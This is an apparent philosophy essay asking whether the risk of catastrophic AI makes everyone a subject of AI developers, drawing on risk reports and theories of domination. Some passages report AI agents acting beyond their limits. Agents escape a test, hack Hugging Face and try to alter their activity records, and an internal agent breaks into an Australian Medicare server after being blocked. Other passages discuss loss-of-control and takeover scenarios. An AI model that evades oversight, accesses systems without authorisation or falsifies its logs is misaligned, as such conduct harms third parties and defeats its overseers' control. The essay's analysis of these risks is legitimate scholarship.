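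A remote island might keep out an engineered virus by closing its borders, as New Zealand largely did with the coronavirus in 2020, but most people could only wait for a vaccine. Chan and colleagues explain why it might come too late even if AI helped design it. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time.

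Cyberattacks are different, because attack and defence both consist largely of software. Chan and colleagues think the two could keep pace, while Bengio and colleagues are unsure which will gain more from AI. Engineers can also restart a power station after an attack, although patients may have died during the outage.

The exposure thesis is about individuals, and nobody can compensate the dead. Mass harm is therefore irreversible for the people it kills, even though a society can recover from losing a tenth of its population, as Europe recovered from worse plagues.

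### Extinction and loss of control

Human extinction would be inescapable and irreversible because it would leave no survivors. People disagree about whether AI could cause it. The route that worries researchers most is loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They think this would require systems to have the ability to defeat human control, a tendency to use that ability, and access to computers or infrastructure through which they could do so.

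Chan and colleagues describe how the first of these might arrive quickly. AI already does much of the work of building AI. Anthropic reported that its systems wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code in May 2026. It also reported that the share of its research and development that these systems completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August. If AI could do all of this work, one company's computers could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. They would build better systems, which would be better researchers. Chan and colleagues call this an "intelligence explosion" if it compresses years of progress into months or less.

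Whether progress would speed up depends on the returns to research effort, called r. New ideas usually get harder to find, so keeping up the same pace takes more and more work. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because each advance then adds enough AI labour to outweigh this difficulty, and gradually slows if r is below 1. Estimates of r for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else held research back, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half.

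Those are large assumptions, and Chan and colleagues admit that the data are limited. Researchers test ideas by running experiments on expensive computers, and having more AI researchers would not by itself provide more computers. Training a leading model can take three months or longer. GPT-6, an OpenAI model, still fails some debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

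If the explosion happened, people who no longer did the research would have fewer chances to notice problems and might lose the skill to fix them. A misaligned system, one whose behaviour conflicts with what its developers intend, could tamper with its successors or spread to computers its developers did not control. In the GovAI summary of the paper, Chan and colleagues warn that superintelligent systems could "irreversibly escape human control".

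In July 2026, agents escaped from a test in which OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 of them to work separately on cybersecurity exercises. They coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to alter the records of their actions. Bengio and colleagues had judged in February that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, but their evidence was from before December 2025. The incident is a reason to recheck that judgement but does not overturn it, because breaking into one company is far easier than surviving a worldwide effort to shut the agents down.

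An escape counts as loss of control only if people cannot regain control at an acceptable cost, so loss of control is nearly irreversible by definition. This does not show how many escapes would be nearly irreversible, and the one at Hugging Face was not.

### Lock-in

People could permanently lose control even if AI systems obey their operators. Chan and colleagues also fear that an intelligence explosion could give one state or company a decisive lead over everyone else. Governments, courts and rival firms can check each other only while none of them is vastly more capable than the rest. Automating the work of the state could also reduce the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs. Many dictatorships have fallen when soldiers refused to shoot or officials stopped turning up for work, but such refusals would matter much less if machines did those jobs.

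Unlike extinction, lock-in would spare the people who controlled the systems, and their friends might benefit greatly. Other people could escape only if some part of the world remained outside the rulers' control.

It is also harder to be sure that lock-in would be permanent than that extinction would be, since extinction is irreversible by definition. Every past regime has been open to change sooner or later, and Chan and colleagues accept that checks on power might survive if AI spread quickly enough to rivals. A system that ran itself could break this pattern, but there is no known example of one that has. The claim that lock-in would be irreversible is therefore a prediction about politics over centuries.

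### How far experts disagree

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. The median estimate of the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was 5 per cent. Because this wording combines extinction with lock-in, a researcher who feared only a machine-run dictatorship could have given the same 5 per cent answer as one who feared only extinction.

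A forecasting tournament held in 2022, described in Ezra Karger and colleagues' *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), distinguished the outcomes more clearly. The median AI specialist gave a 12 per cent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period before 2100, and a 3 per cent chance that it would cause extinction by then. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, gave about 2 per cent and 0.4 per cent. The two groups argued for months but hardly changed each other's minds. Both studies predate today's systems, so they are better evidence of how much experts disagree than of what experts would say now.

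Even the superforecasters' figure would be frightening if it were reliable. A 0.4 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 32 million expected deaths, compared with eight for a collider with a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the Earth. But the physicists could cite the Moon's survival under cosmic rays as evidence that colliders were safe, and no comparable record exists for machines more capable than people. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) that such estimates rest on neither past cases nor an established theory, and that governments should not base decisions on them.

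Their objection applies to low estimates as much as to high ones, but in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they also give reasons to expect the danger to be manageable. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. They argue that companies will not let an AI system make important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones, so people should notice dangerous behaviour before it can do much damage.

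This is convincing about hospitals and banks, which have good reasons to be slow. It is less convincing about AI companies, which can use a new system in their own research almost immediately, and this is the kind of use that most worries Chan and colleagues. A defender of Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a brilliant system in a laboratory still has to run experiments, obtain materials and deal with institutions before it can change the outside world. Chan and colleagues concede that these delays could keep even superhuman systems from speeding up technology very much. The disagreement is largely about whether a system could gain power in the outside world even if nobody there has chosen to adopt it.

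Kapoor helped write the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and Narayanan and Hinton were senior advisers to it. The report gives no single probability for loss of control and describes expert opinion as one that "varies greatly". Some experts find loss of control implausible because they expect that AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that people will detect dangerous behaviour in time. Others think it likely enough to prepare for.

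### Refusing to use AI, or living far from its makers

A person who distrusts AI can refuse to use it, but this protects her only from dangers that come through her own use. She will not follow a chatbot's bad medical advice or come to depend on one for company. An engineered virus could still infect her as easily as it infects a frequent chatbot user, and an attack on the electricity supply would cut off her power too.

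Where she lives makes little difference either. Over half the population uses AI in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, according to Bengio and colleagues, and under a tenth in many poorer countries. The danger of a catastrophe is spread differently. A country with few users and weak hospitals might suffer more from an engineered pandemic than Singapore would, although it had gained less from AI. Emigrating would not help its citizens, since a virus can reach any country and human extinction would include people everywhere.

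Governments have more options than individuals, and those with AI developers on their territory have the most, because they can regulate the developers directly. Chan and colleagues want these governments to consider placing auditors inside the companies, requiring reports on how much AI research AI does, and limiting how fast capabilities may grow. They also suggest running certain tests on networks not connected to the internet, and preparing ways to halt particular work in data centres. These proposals show that the exposure is avoidable in principle, but a citizen of Kenya can't vote for the governments that would have to adopt them.

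A government with no AI developers in its country can still restrict which AI systems may run its power grid or move money between its banks. It can also repair old software, pay for medical defences against engineered diseases and plan for emergencies. These measures work best against misuse, because the damage from an attack depends partly on how well the victims have prepared. They would also limit the harm from an AI agent that accessed the wrong computer by mistake. They would do much less against a system able to overcome every state that tried to stop it. A small country's protection from such a system depends on agreements among larger countries, which it can help negotiate but cannot enforce.

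### Released models and reversed decisions

A model's "weights" are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. A company that keeps them private can change the model or cut off its users. If it publishes them, anyone can download a copy and run it. Websites can take down their copies, which deters casual users, but Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can recall the copies people already have. People with a copy can also remove the model's safeguards by training it further.

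Suppose a company learned that a model it had released a month earlier could help people make a nerve agent. It could withdraw the model that afternoon if the weights were private, but could only warn everyone if they were public. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best public models were less than a year behind the best private ones. If a company withholds a dangerous ability, somebody else may therefore publish a model that has it only some months later.

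An irreversible release need not cause irreversible harm. Public weights let researchers look for flaws, and they let poorer countries adapt models that they could never afford to train. They can also help people defend themselves. Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's co-founder Clément Delangue said the company had used a Chinese model against OpenAI's agents because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools. People who mainly fear lock-in may even have a reason to support publishing weights, since nobody could easily monopolise a technology if everyone had a copy. But publishing them would also make misuse harder to prevent, so people who worry about different outcomes may reasonably want opposite policies.

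Decisions made before a release are much easier to reverse. In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September it paused training again, and the Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

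These decisions in 2026 are good evidence that the risk from frontier AI, unlike the weather, comes from people who can stop. But a company that stops can start again, as OpenAI did in August, and its pause does not bind its competitors. Shelving a release also removes only some of the danger, because the developer can still use the unreleased model internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were internal ones.

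People outside the companies could not have ordered these pauses, at least not quickly. Most of them cannot reverse their exposure themselves, though someone else could. Nobody could reverse a catastrophe that killed them, or the publication of the weights of a model that made such a catastrophe possible.

### What the developers told the Security Council

On 23 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic addressed the United Nations Security Council at a meeting chaired by France. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that badly managed AI could endanger "humanity as a whole", according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. He warned that AI could help terrorists make biological weapons and that its capabilities could grow beyond its developers' ability to control them. Yeni Şafak's *Tech chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports that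 he called for common global standards for testing models for both dangers.

Sam Altman of OpenAI warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI". He also said that no person, company or country should use the most powerful models to impose its worldview on everyone else. He told the council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", and that accountable governments had to shape them.

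We should be careful about treating these warnings as evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. A company gains prestige, and perhaps investors, by describing its product as powerful enough to threaten humanity. It may also prefer rules that it has helped to write. But the speakers had less reason to exaggerate when they said who was deciding. Altman did not tell the council, as he could have, that existing governments were already handling the matter.

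Both men also said they could slow down. Amodei promised that Anthropic would do so "as much as necessary" to make each new release safe. According to Zee News' *‘Too powerful, too intimidating’*, Altman said that companies had slowed development on their own before and would do it again. Bengio, who also spoke, told the council not to believe companies that said they were trapped in a race, because their own choices had created it. He also called AI a threat that no member of the council could contain alone.

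The council's members did not agree on what to do about it. The day before, Donald Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and that the United States would watch the technology closely but encourage its growth. Amodei's proposals were fairly modest. He suggested starting with agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons and a system for telling other countries about serious incidents.

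### An AI agent on the Medicare portal

Such a system would have helped Australia that summer. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was researching medical spending there. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* traces what happened using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament on 23 November.

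The agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a website with statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. When the site blocked access to some of the information, the agent found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file.

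OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, while reviewing billions of earlier test and training runs. It told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing an address for public tip-offs. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed the email the next day. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the website offline that evening, 88 days after the agent had got in. The prime minister's office learned of it on 19 September, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced it on 24 September. It was then possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

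Australians had not agreed to any of this and had no vote on how a company in San Francisco trained its agents. Their government did not know that the agent was on the Medicare site, and a woman in Perth who had never used ChatGPT could not have kept the agent off it. In these respects, she was in much the same position as anyone exposed to a catastrophe from frontier AI.

But the harm was far smaller. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, deleted anything or kept its access. The agent had obtained combined health statistics and the names of internal files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". The government could also fix the weakness. The website ran on an old system, so the responsible minister asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected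 one.

Australia could also demand an explanation. On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney and apologised. Altman had declined to attend, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Committee members asked why the company had not gone straight to ministers. Kwon said his colleagues had thought of the breach as a technical problem and wanted to understand it before telling anyone, which he said had been a mistake.

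KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI had already begun monitoring models in real time during training, with an alarm for unauthorised contact with the internet. The company had recently told New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. It also said it would support a law requiring companies to disclose such incidents. By late November, the government was planning dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027.

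The breach was one of many incidents. In September Marles thought the agents' contact with three other Australian websites was entirely normal. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it not public, on at least five federal and state government websites. It had also notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

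The inquiry could question OpenAI about Medicare because the company had reported its own agent, though late. Kwon agreed that Australia might not have discovered the breach if OpenAI had never sent the email.

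## Does catastrophic AI risk make everyone a subject of its developers?

The woman in Perth could do nothing about OpenAI's agent on the Medicare site, and she could do even less about a far more capable agent that nobody could switch off. If being helpless in the face of other people's decisions can make someone their subject, frontier AI should be the clearest case. The argument goes like this:

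1. The companies that develop frontier AI knowingly expose everyone to a risk of catastrophe.
2. Nobody can escape the risk, nobody could undo the catastrophe, and it would decide everyone's basic life prospects.
3. Whoever controls a danger of this kind has a settled power over the terms on which the people exposed to it live.
4. Whoever has a settled power over the terms on which people live rules them.
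5. So the developers rule everyone.
6. Everyone subject to a decision, and nobody else, should have a say in it.
7. So everyone should have a say in whether and how the developers continue.

If step 5 is true, everyone the danger affects is also subject to the companies that create it. The all-affected principle and the all-subjected principle would then select the same electorate, the whole of humanity, and people who disagree about Nozick's suitors could agree about AI. AI risk might therefore remove the practical difference between being affected and being subject, though the two ideas would remain distinct. Similarly, if every adult in a village owned a share in its dairy, a vote of the villagers and a vote of the shareholders would include the same people, but living in the village would not be the same as owning a share.

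Most of the steps have defenders in print. Altman and Amodei told the Security Council something close to step 1. Bengio, Chan and their colleagues describe outcomes that fit step 2, although Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can say how likely they are. Step 4 repeats half of the definition of a subject, and Dahl and Miller defend versions of step 6. The argument depends most on step 3, and anyone defending it has to go beyond the published accounts of risk and domination, which concern unchecked power over people's choices rather than rule. The complete argument is therefore a reconstruction that none of these writers has put forward.

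### Writers who come close

*The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, an opinion piece in the online magazine Truthdig, comes closest to step 5. It accuses the AI companies of "a form of tyranny" because they are trying to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, without the public's permission. In 2016, it recalls, Altman told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning to let much of the world elect representatives to a new governing board. He said that if he were an outsider, he would want to know why these people got to decide what happened to him. According to the piece, OpenAI never did what he had promised.

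Altman's question is a good one, but most of the magazine's reasons for speaking of tyranny are about people being affected. It argues that people should have a voice because the technology will affect everyone everywhere. It also imagines a fertiliser company in Toronto whose chief executive announces that a new compound might explode and kill everyone in North America. The authorities would rightly hurry to arrest him for endangering people, but nobody would think he had been ruling North America.

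In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) bases his argument on consent. He describes a taxi ride with two close relatives in which a canal bridge begins to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing them all. A sensible passenger would refuse. If the driver jumped without the passengers' permission, he would wrong them because he risked their lives, not because he governed them.

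In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to banning superintelligence, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. This is a reasonable demand, but it differs from the consent the taxi passengers could give, because two of them cannot permit the driver to risk the life of the third. If 60 per cent of humanity voted to go ahead, about three billion people would face the danger without having agreed to it. A majority can commit a minority only if they all belong to a group entitled to decide the matter by vote. Whether humanity is such a group for this purpose is an instance of the boundary problem, so the appeal to consent cannot solve that problem.

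In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) warn against giving a tiny minority privileged influence over the fate of the human species. They mainly mean the scholars who study threats to humanity's survival, many of whom work at a few elite universities with money from very rich donors. Since nobody knows which moral theory is correct, Cremer and Kemp think it important to find out which risks a much wider range of people would consider worth taking. That would be a good reason to consult widely even if the minority ruled nobody.

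*Digital Domination* (2025) argues that AI already subjects its users to arbitrary and unaccountable power. Its examples are the algorithms behind advertising and social media, which shape what people do and think without directly interfering in their lives. An algorithm that selects what someone reads every day, and can be changed at any time, is more like McHooligan's control over the temperature than like a collider. But a company has this power only over people who use a working product, whereas an engineered virus could kill someone who had never been online.

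### What it could mean to be a subject of OpenAI

Taken literally, step 5 means that the developers rule everyone, much as Australia rules its residents. A more modest claim is that the developers rule nobody, but the people they expose have the same complaint as people who live under a government they cannot vote for. In both cases, others make life-and-death decisions without having to answer to the people affected. One could also say that subjection comes in degrees, and that exposure to catastrophic AI risk is a high degree of it.

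Only the literal claim leads to step 7 without a change to step 6. If the exposed merely share a complaint with the subjects of an unelected government, step 6 has to give a say to everyone with that complaint, whether or not anyone rules them. If subjection comes in degrees, step 6 needs either a threshold above which people get a say or a rule that gives people more of a say the more subject they are.

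### Companies that give no orders

The most obvious objection to the literal claim is that AI developers don't tell the public what to do. They publish terms of use, but these apply only to customers, so someone who ignores OpenAI altogether has not disobeyed it.

The best reply is that someone can rule without giving orders. The man who barricaded himself in the powder room had power over the others on the ship before he demanded anything, because they had good reason not to annoy him. Developers can likewise start, pause and resume work that might kill everyone, and it would be strange if this gave them no power over the people who might die.

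If the danger gave AI companies such power, we would expect people to try to please them for fear that they might otherwise cause a catastrophe. Governments do court these companies, but they want jobs, tax revenue and military advantages. Ministers would court them just as eagerly if the danger disappeared and the technology remained as useful, but would probably shut them down if only the danger remained. Most of the companies' influence therefore seems to come from what they can offer.

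A company can benefit from the danger in one way, by warning a government that strict rules would allow a less careful rival, or a hostile country, to build the most powerful systems first. Truthdig points out that Amodei has repeatedly described the race to build superintelligence as one between the democratic United States and authoritarian China. A government that accepts such a warning may regulate less. But an arms manufacturer also profits from its customers' fear of their enemies, and this doesn't put it in the position of the man with the match, because others control the danger it warns about.

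The reply does show that the objection depends on how developers behave. If a company threatened to release a dangerous model unless a government dropped a lawsuit, it would be giving the government an order and would have the means to enforce it.

### Accidents and power at will

Loss of control raises a different problem for the literal claim. Domination in Pettit's sense requires the power to interfere at will, but a company whose system has escaped cannot decide whom the system harms or when it stops. Someone who keeps a lion that obeys him has his neighbours at his mercy. If the lion obeys nobody, he endangers them just as much, but he cannot control what it does to them and is in danger himself.

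One could reply that developers intentionally risk an accident, even if the accident itself may be unintended, because somebody decides to start each training run knowing that the resulting system might escape. For Pettit, making one of a person's options more dangerous can also count as interference, as when the driverless vans make it more dangerous to play in the street.

The risk of extinction is different because it does not depend on what the exposed person chooses. The woman in Perth is equally likely to die in such a catastrophe whether she goes to work, stays in bed or joins a protest. Nobody has made one of her options more dangerous to steer her towards another.

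A large risk could still influence a person's choices. If a catastrophe had a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, a woman of 35 who planned to retire at 65 would have only a 55 per cent chance of reaching retirement without one. She might sensibly stop paying into a pension, or decide against years of training for a new career. If the risk were instead 5 per cent over the whole thirty years, her pension would be worth only about a twentieth less to her, and she would probably keep saving. So whoever controlled the danger could make some of her plans less attractive, but would have to create a very large risk to change them much.

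On Pettit's account, someone can dominate others without wanting anything from them. A developer comes fairly close to dominating everyone if it knows how dangerous its work is and can decide, without outside checks, how much danger they must live with. How close depends on whether regulators, courts or governments could stop it in time. But people can endanger others without checks and still not rule them, as in the drunk driving example. Pettit's account therefore supports the modest claim about a shared complaint better than the literal claim that everyone is a subject of AI developers.

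### Kolodny's genuine relationships

Kolodny's account of social hierarchy suggests another objection. As Pettit explains it, one person can be another's inferior only within a "genuine relationship" between individual human beings who interact with each other. The inequality must also register with them, for example because the stronger party uses his power or the weaker one submits to it. On this account, a goatherd in northern Kenya who has no dealings with Sam Altman, and may never have heard of him, isn't his inferior. He can't be OpenAI's inferior either, because Kolodny thinks it is "a kind of category mistake" to rank a person below a collective body.

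If this were a test of who rules whom, it would exclude too much, because a state is also a collective body and plainly rules its citizens. We could instead ask whether an individual who runs the organisation, such as Altman, has a genuine relationship with the goatherd. Kolodny's remarks about caste suggest that they need not have met to have one. But people in a caste society share customs about who must give way to whom and who may marry whom, and no such customs connect Altman with the goatherd.

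A better reply is to give up the claim that the goatherd is anyone's inferior. In Pettit's view, a person can be dominated without knowing it, and a company or council can dominate him. Kolodny himself accepts that being subject to what he calls "alien power" may be objectionable, although he considers inferiority a more obvious complaint. The goatherd can therefore complain that strangers have unchecked power over his survival, even if they are not his superiors.

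The two accounts also differ about what the powerful can do to remedy the problem. Pettit notes that on Kolodny's view a stronger party could presumably end the subordination, though not the domination, by refusing to use or endorse its power. Altman seemed to refuse to endorse his when he told the Security Council that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. But his company kept making them, so the speech did not reduce its power over the people it exposes to the risk.

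### Several companies and a virus laboratory

No single developer decides how great the danger will be. Suppose five companies each have an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 4.9 per cent, and if one company closes, it falls only to 3.9 per cent. It may fall by less if the others hire that company's staff and take over its customers. Bostrom (2026) likewise remarks in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that nobody fully controls when superintelligence will arrive.

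This resembles the reply that the 33 European states could give about the climate. But no European state could have overheated Portugal alone, whereas a single AI company might be able to cause a catastrophe without help from the others. Having several developers therefore does not prevent each of them from using the danger as leverage. If five men stood in the ship's powder room with lit matches, the passengers would have reason to humour all five. It does mean that no developer could guarantee safety in exchange for compliance, because its rivals might cause the catastrophe anyway.

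Perhaps the companies rule people together. Maheshwari and Nyholm intend their account of domination to cover risks that many people create without coordinating. But ruling people together seems to require more than endangering them at the same time. Pettit thinks that a collective can dominate someone if its members knowingly pursue a common goal under a common plan. He distinguishes collectives that make new plans as circumstances change, such as a local council, from those that follow plans they already have, such as a team of lifeguards. Even a group without an organisation may dominate someone. Hostile racists in a café, for example, dominate a person who walks in if each knows that the others would support him in taunting her.

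AI companies are rivals, and none of them can rely on the others to support it against the public. If they agreed on how fast to develop new systems, they would be much more like Pettit's council. The agreement would probably make the world safer, but it would also give a few companies joint control over the danger, which they don't have now. They would then have a stronger claim to be protecting everyone, and the public would have more reason to question their authority to do so.

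Another objection is that if exposing everyone to the risk of an irreversible catastrophe makes an AI company their ruler, a few virologists may have ruled everyone too, which seems absurd. In 2011, scientists in the Netherlands and the United States announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Critics feared that a leak could start a pandemic.

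A defender of the argument can say that one laboratory posed too small a risk to decide anyone's basic life prospects, and that a government could have closed it. That reply works for the actual laboratory, but virologists at a far more dangerous one would not rule anyone either, just as the directors of the imagined collider did not. The virologists could become powerful if they were willing to release the virus and said so, as the leaders of a nuclear-armed state can threaten to launch missiles. Foreign governments defer to nuclear powers because the leaders of those states can choose whom to strike and when, while virologists who merely fear a leak cannot choose whom it will harm or when.

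The defender's better answer is that an AI system, or a company equipped with one, might govern the survivors of a catastrophe, whereas a virus would not.

### What a halt would do

People who think that AI developers wrong everyone often want to stop them. But a halt would also bind everyone, since it would forbid research in every participating country, and it might lead to deaths, which are irreversible.

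Bostrom, a philosopher who has long warned about the dangers of AI, argues for building superintelligence. He compares it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he hopes that superintelligence would cure diseases and reverse ageing. If it could save all of them, each year of delay would lead to about 62 million preventable deaths.

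His simplest model assumes that people alive today can expect to live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. With it, they would have the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds for as long as they lived, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it now carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises average life expectancy whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

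which means whenever x is below about 97 per cent. Nearly all of this result depends on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the same calculation would allow a risk of at most one in three.

Bostrom's later models support more caution. They account for safety research that lowers the risk over time, and for people who care less about distant years or dislike gambling with their lives. Under many assumptions, the best course in these models is to develop the technology quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before full use while researchers test the actual system. Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist, and he says that his models alone do not settle what governments should do.

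Häggström objects that most people would never accept such odds for the chance of a very long life, and that Bostrom says nothing about consent. The comparison with surgery makes the omission more noticeable, because a surgeon who thought an operation would greatly increase a patient's life expectancy would still need her consent. Building superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone, including people who had refused it.

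But Bostrom's argument also creates a problem for the exposure thesis. Suppose a man of 75 with heart disease would live for centuries if the technology arrived in time. A twenty-year halt would probably kill him. He could not escape it, nobody could undo his death, and the halt would have decided his basic life prospects. If developers rule people by exposing them to catastrophe, the governments behind the halt would seem to rule him in the same way, even if he lived in a country that had not joined it.

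One reply is that the heart disease would kill him, whereas the developers would create a new danger, and the exposure thesis requires the risk to come from somebody. That is true, but someone who sinks a lifeboat on its way to a drowning man can't defend himself by pointing out that he did not put the man in the water. Perhaps a halt is different because the AI that could save him does not exist yet, and may kill everyone if anyone builds it. These are good reasons to think a halt might be easier to justify than the risk it prevents, but they don't explain why only the developers would count as rulers.

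A halt to AI development would most clearly subject developers and their staff to rule, because officials would forbid them to continue and punish them if they did. Bostrom also fears that enforcing a pause could require a strong control apparatus and make the future more totalitarian. This need not happen, since states have banned other dangerous work without becoming dictatorships. But the possibility shows that reducing people's exposure to a danger may require more rule over them, which would be puzzling if exposure and rule were the same thing.

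### Protection instead of a vote

Someone could accept that developers seriously wrong the people they expose and still deny that those people should get a vote. Perhaps the people exposed have a right to safety that their governments should protect. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. They combine the right to life with the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify putting off preventive measures if delay could have irreversible consequences.

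If Druzin and colleagues are right, a woman in Perth can demand protection without showing that OpenAI rules her or how likely a catastrophe is. A government could protect her on expert advice alone. The duty also falls on states, which can make laws and close laboratories, so there is no need to treat the company as a government. The argument could fail for the same reason the Portuguese applicants lost in Strasbourg, since a court may find that a state owes human rights duties only to people within its jurisdiction. The goatherd might then have a right to protection by Kenya, which has little control over the danger, but not by the United States.

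If protection replaces a vote, somebody must still decide how much protection is enough. Experts can try to estimate the risk from a new system, but they cannot determine from their expertise how large a risk a cure for cancer would be worth. For example, giving less weight to distant years in Bostrom's models changes some of the recommendations from launching immediately to waiting, and no experiment can show how much weight those years deserve. He also expects people's interests to differ, because the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than young people with comfortable lives.

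A decision about acceptable risk therefore favours some of the people exposed to it over others. Because their interests conflict and no expert can settle the conflict, the case for giving them a say, or at least for leaving the decision to people who answer to them, is stronger. This reason would apply equally if the developers had no power to direct anyone.

### Extinction, lock-in and rule that has not begun

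Steps 1 to 7 treat every AI catastrophe alike, but extinction and lock-in have opposite implications for whether developers rule the people they endanger. Extinction would end every relation of rule, because nobody, including the developers, would be left to give orders or obey them. The irreversibility of extinction makes it worse to risk, but it also means the developers could never govern their victims.

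Under lock-in, by contrast, the survivors would be subjects whether or not the exposure thesis is true. If a company or a state used AI to enforce its commands and nobody could ever remove it from power, that company or state would rule them. If AI systems took power for themselves, they would rule everyone, including the developers. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, treats what such a loss of power would mean as a question that comes before how likely it is. On Pettit's account, at least, it would not matter much whether the new rulers were kind, since the slave of a kind master still depends on his master's will.

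But lock-in is in the future and may never happen. The literal claim is true only if developers rule people now, so anyone defending it has to argue that the power to bring about future rule is already a kind of rule. This is sometimes true. If a general could overthrow the government whenever he liked, and everyone knew it, ministers would ask for his approval before changing anything important. He would have much of a ruler's power even if he never staged a coup. But a cadet who might command the army in thirty years, and might then turn against the government, has no such power.

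Pettit distinguishes two possibilities. It may be possible *for* an agent to interfere with someone, because the agent already has what it needs to do so and knows it. Or it may be possible *that* some agent will acquire this power later. Only the first is domination. People may reasonably fear the second, and should fear it more the likelier it is, but it does not yet put them under anybody's power.

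Today's AI companies are closer to the cadet. To establish lasting rule, a company would have to build systems much more capable than today's, make sure they obeyed it, and overcome governments that could still send police to its offices. It might fail at any of these, whatever it wanted. But if the intelligence explosion that Chan and colleagues describe took place, one company could gain the general's position within months, perhaps before outsiders noticed. It would have the general's power once the remaining obstacles could no longer stop it, even if its business carried on as usual.

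If the all-subjected principle gives a say only to people who are already ruled, then under lock-in they will get one only after it has become useless. The principle can avoid this result by also giving a say to people whom a decision will make subjects. When a country votes on its first constitution, for example, nobody is yet subject to it, but few people would conclude that nobody may vote. Similarly, if a company were deciding whether to launch a system that would govern everyone, everyone would have a claim to take part in the decision.

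Developers have made no such decision, though. They are building systems that might make lasting rule possible. If all potential victims of tyranny had a vote on every decision that could conceivably lead to it, the whole world could vote on who enters a military academy. A defender of early participation needs to say how probable future rule must be to justify it, and there is no agreed figure. Irreversibility is still a good reason to set the threshold low. A country that mistakenly lets an ordinary politician gain too much power may recover at the next election or after a revolution, but people who waited too long to oppose lock-in would have no later chance.

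### A say, a veto and a duty to justify

At present, catastrophic AI risk does not literally make everyone a subject of its developers. Developers can expose everyone to terrible danger, but they do not direct the public, and the danger has not given them settled power over how people live. They could acquire such power by using the danger as a threat or by gaining a decisive lead. Until then, step 3 is false of them, and exposure alone does not establish step 7.

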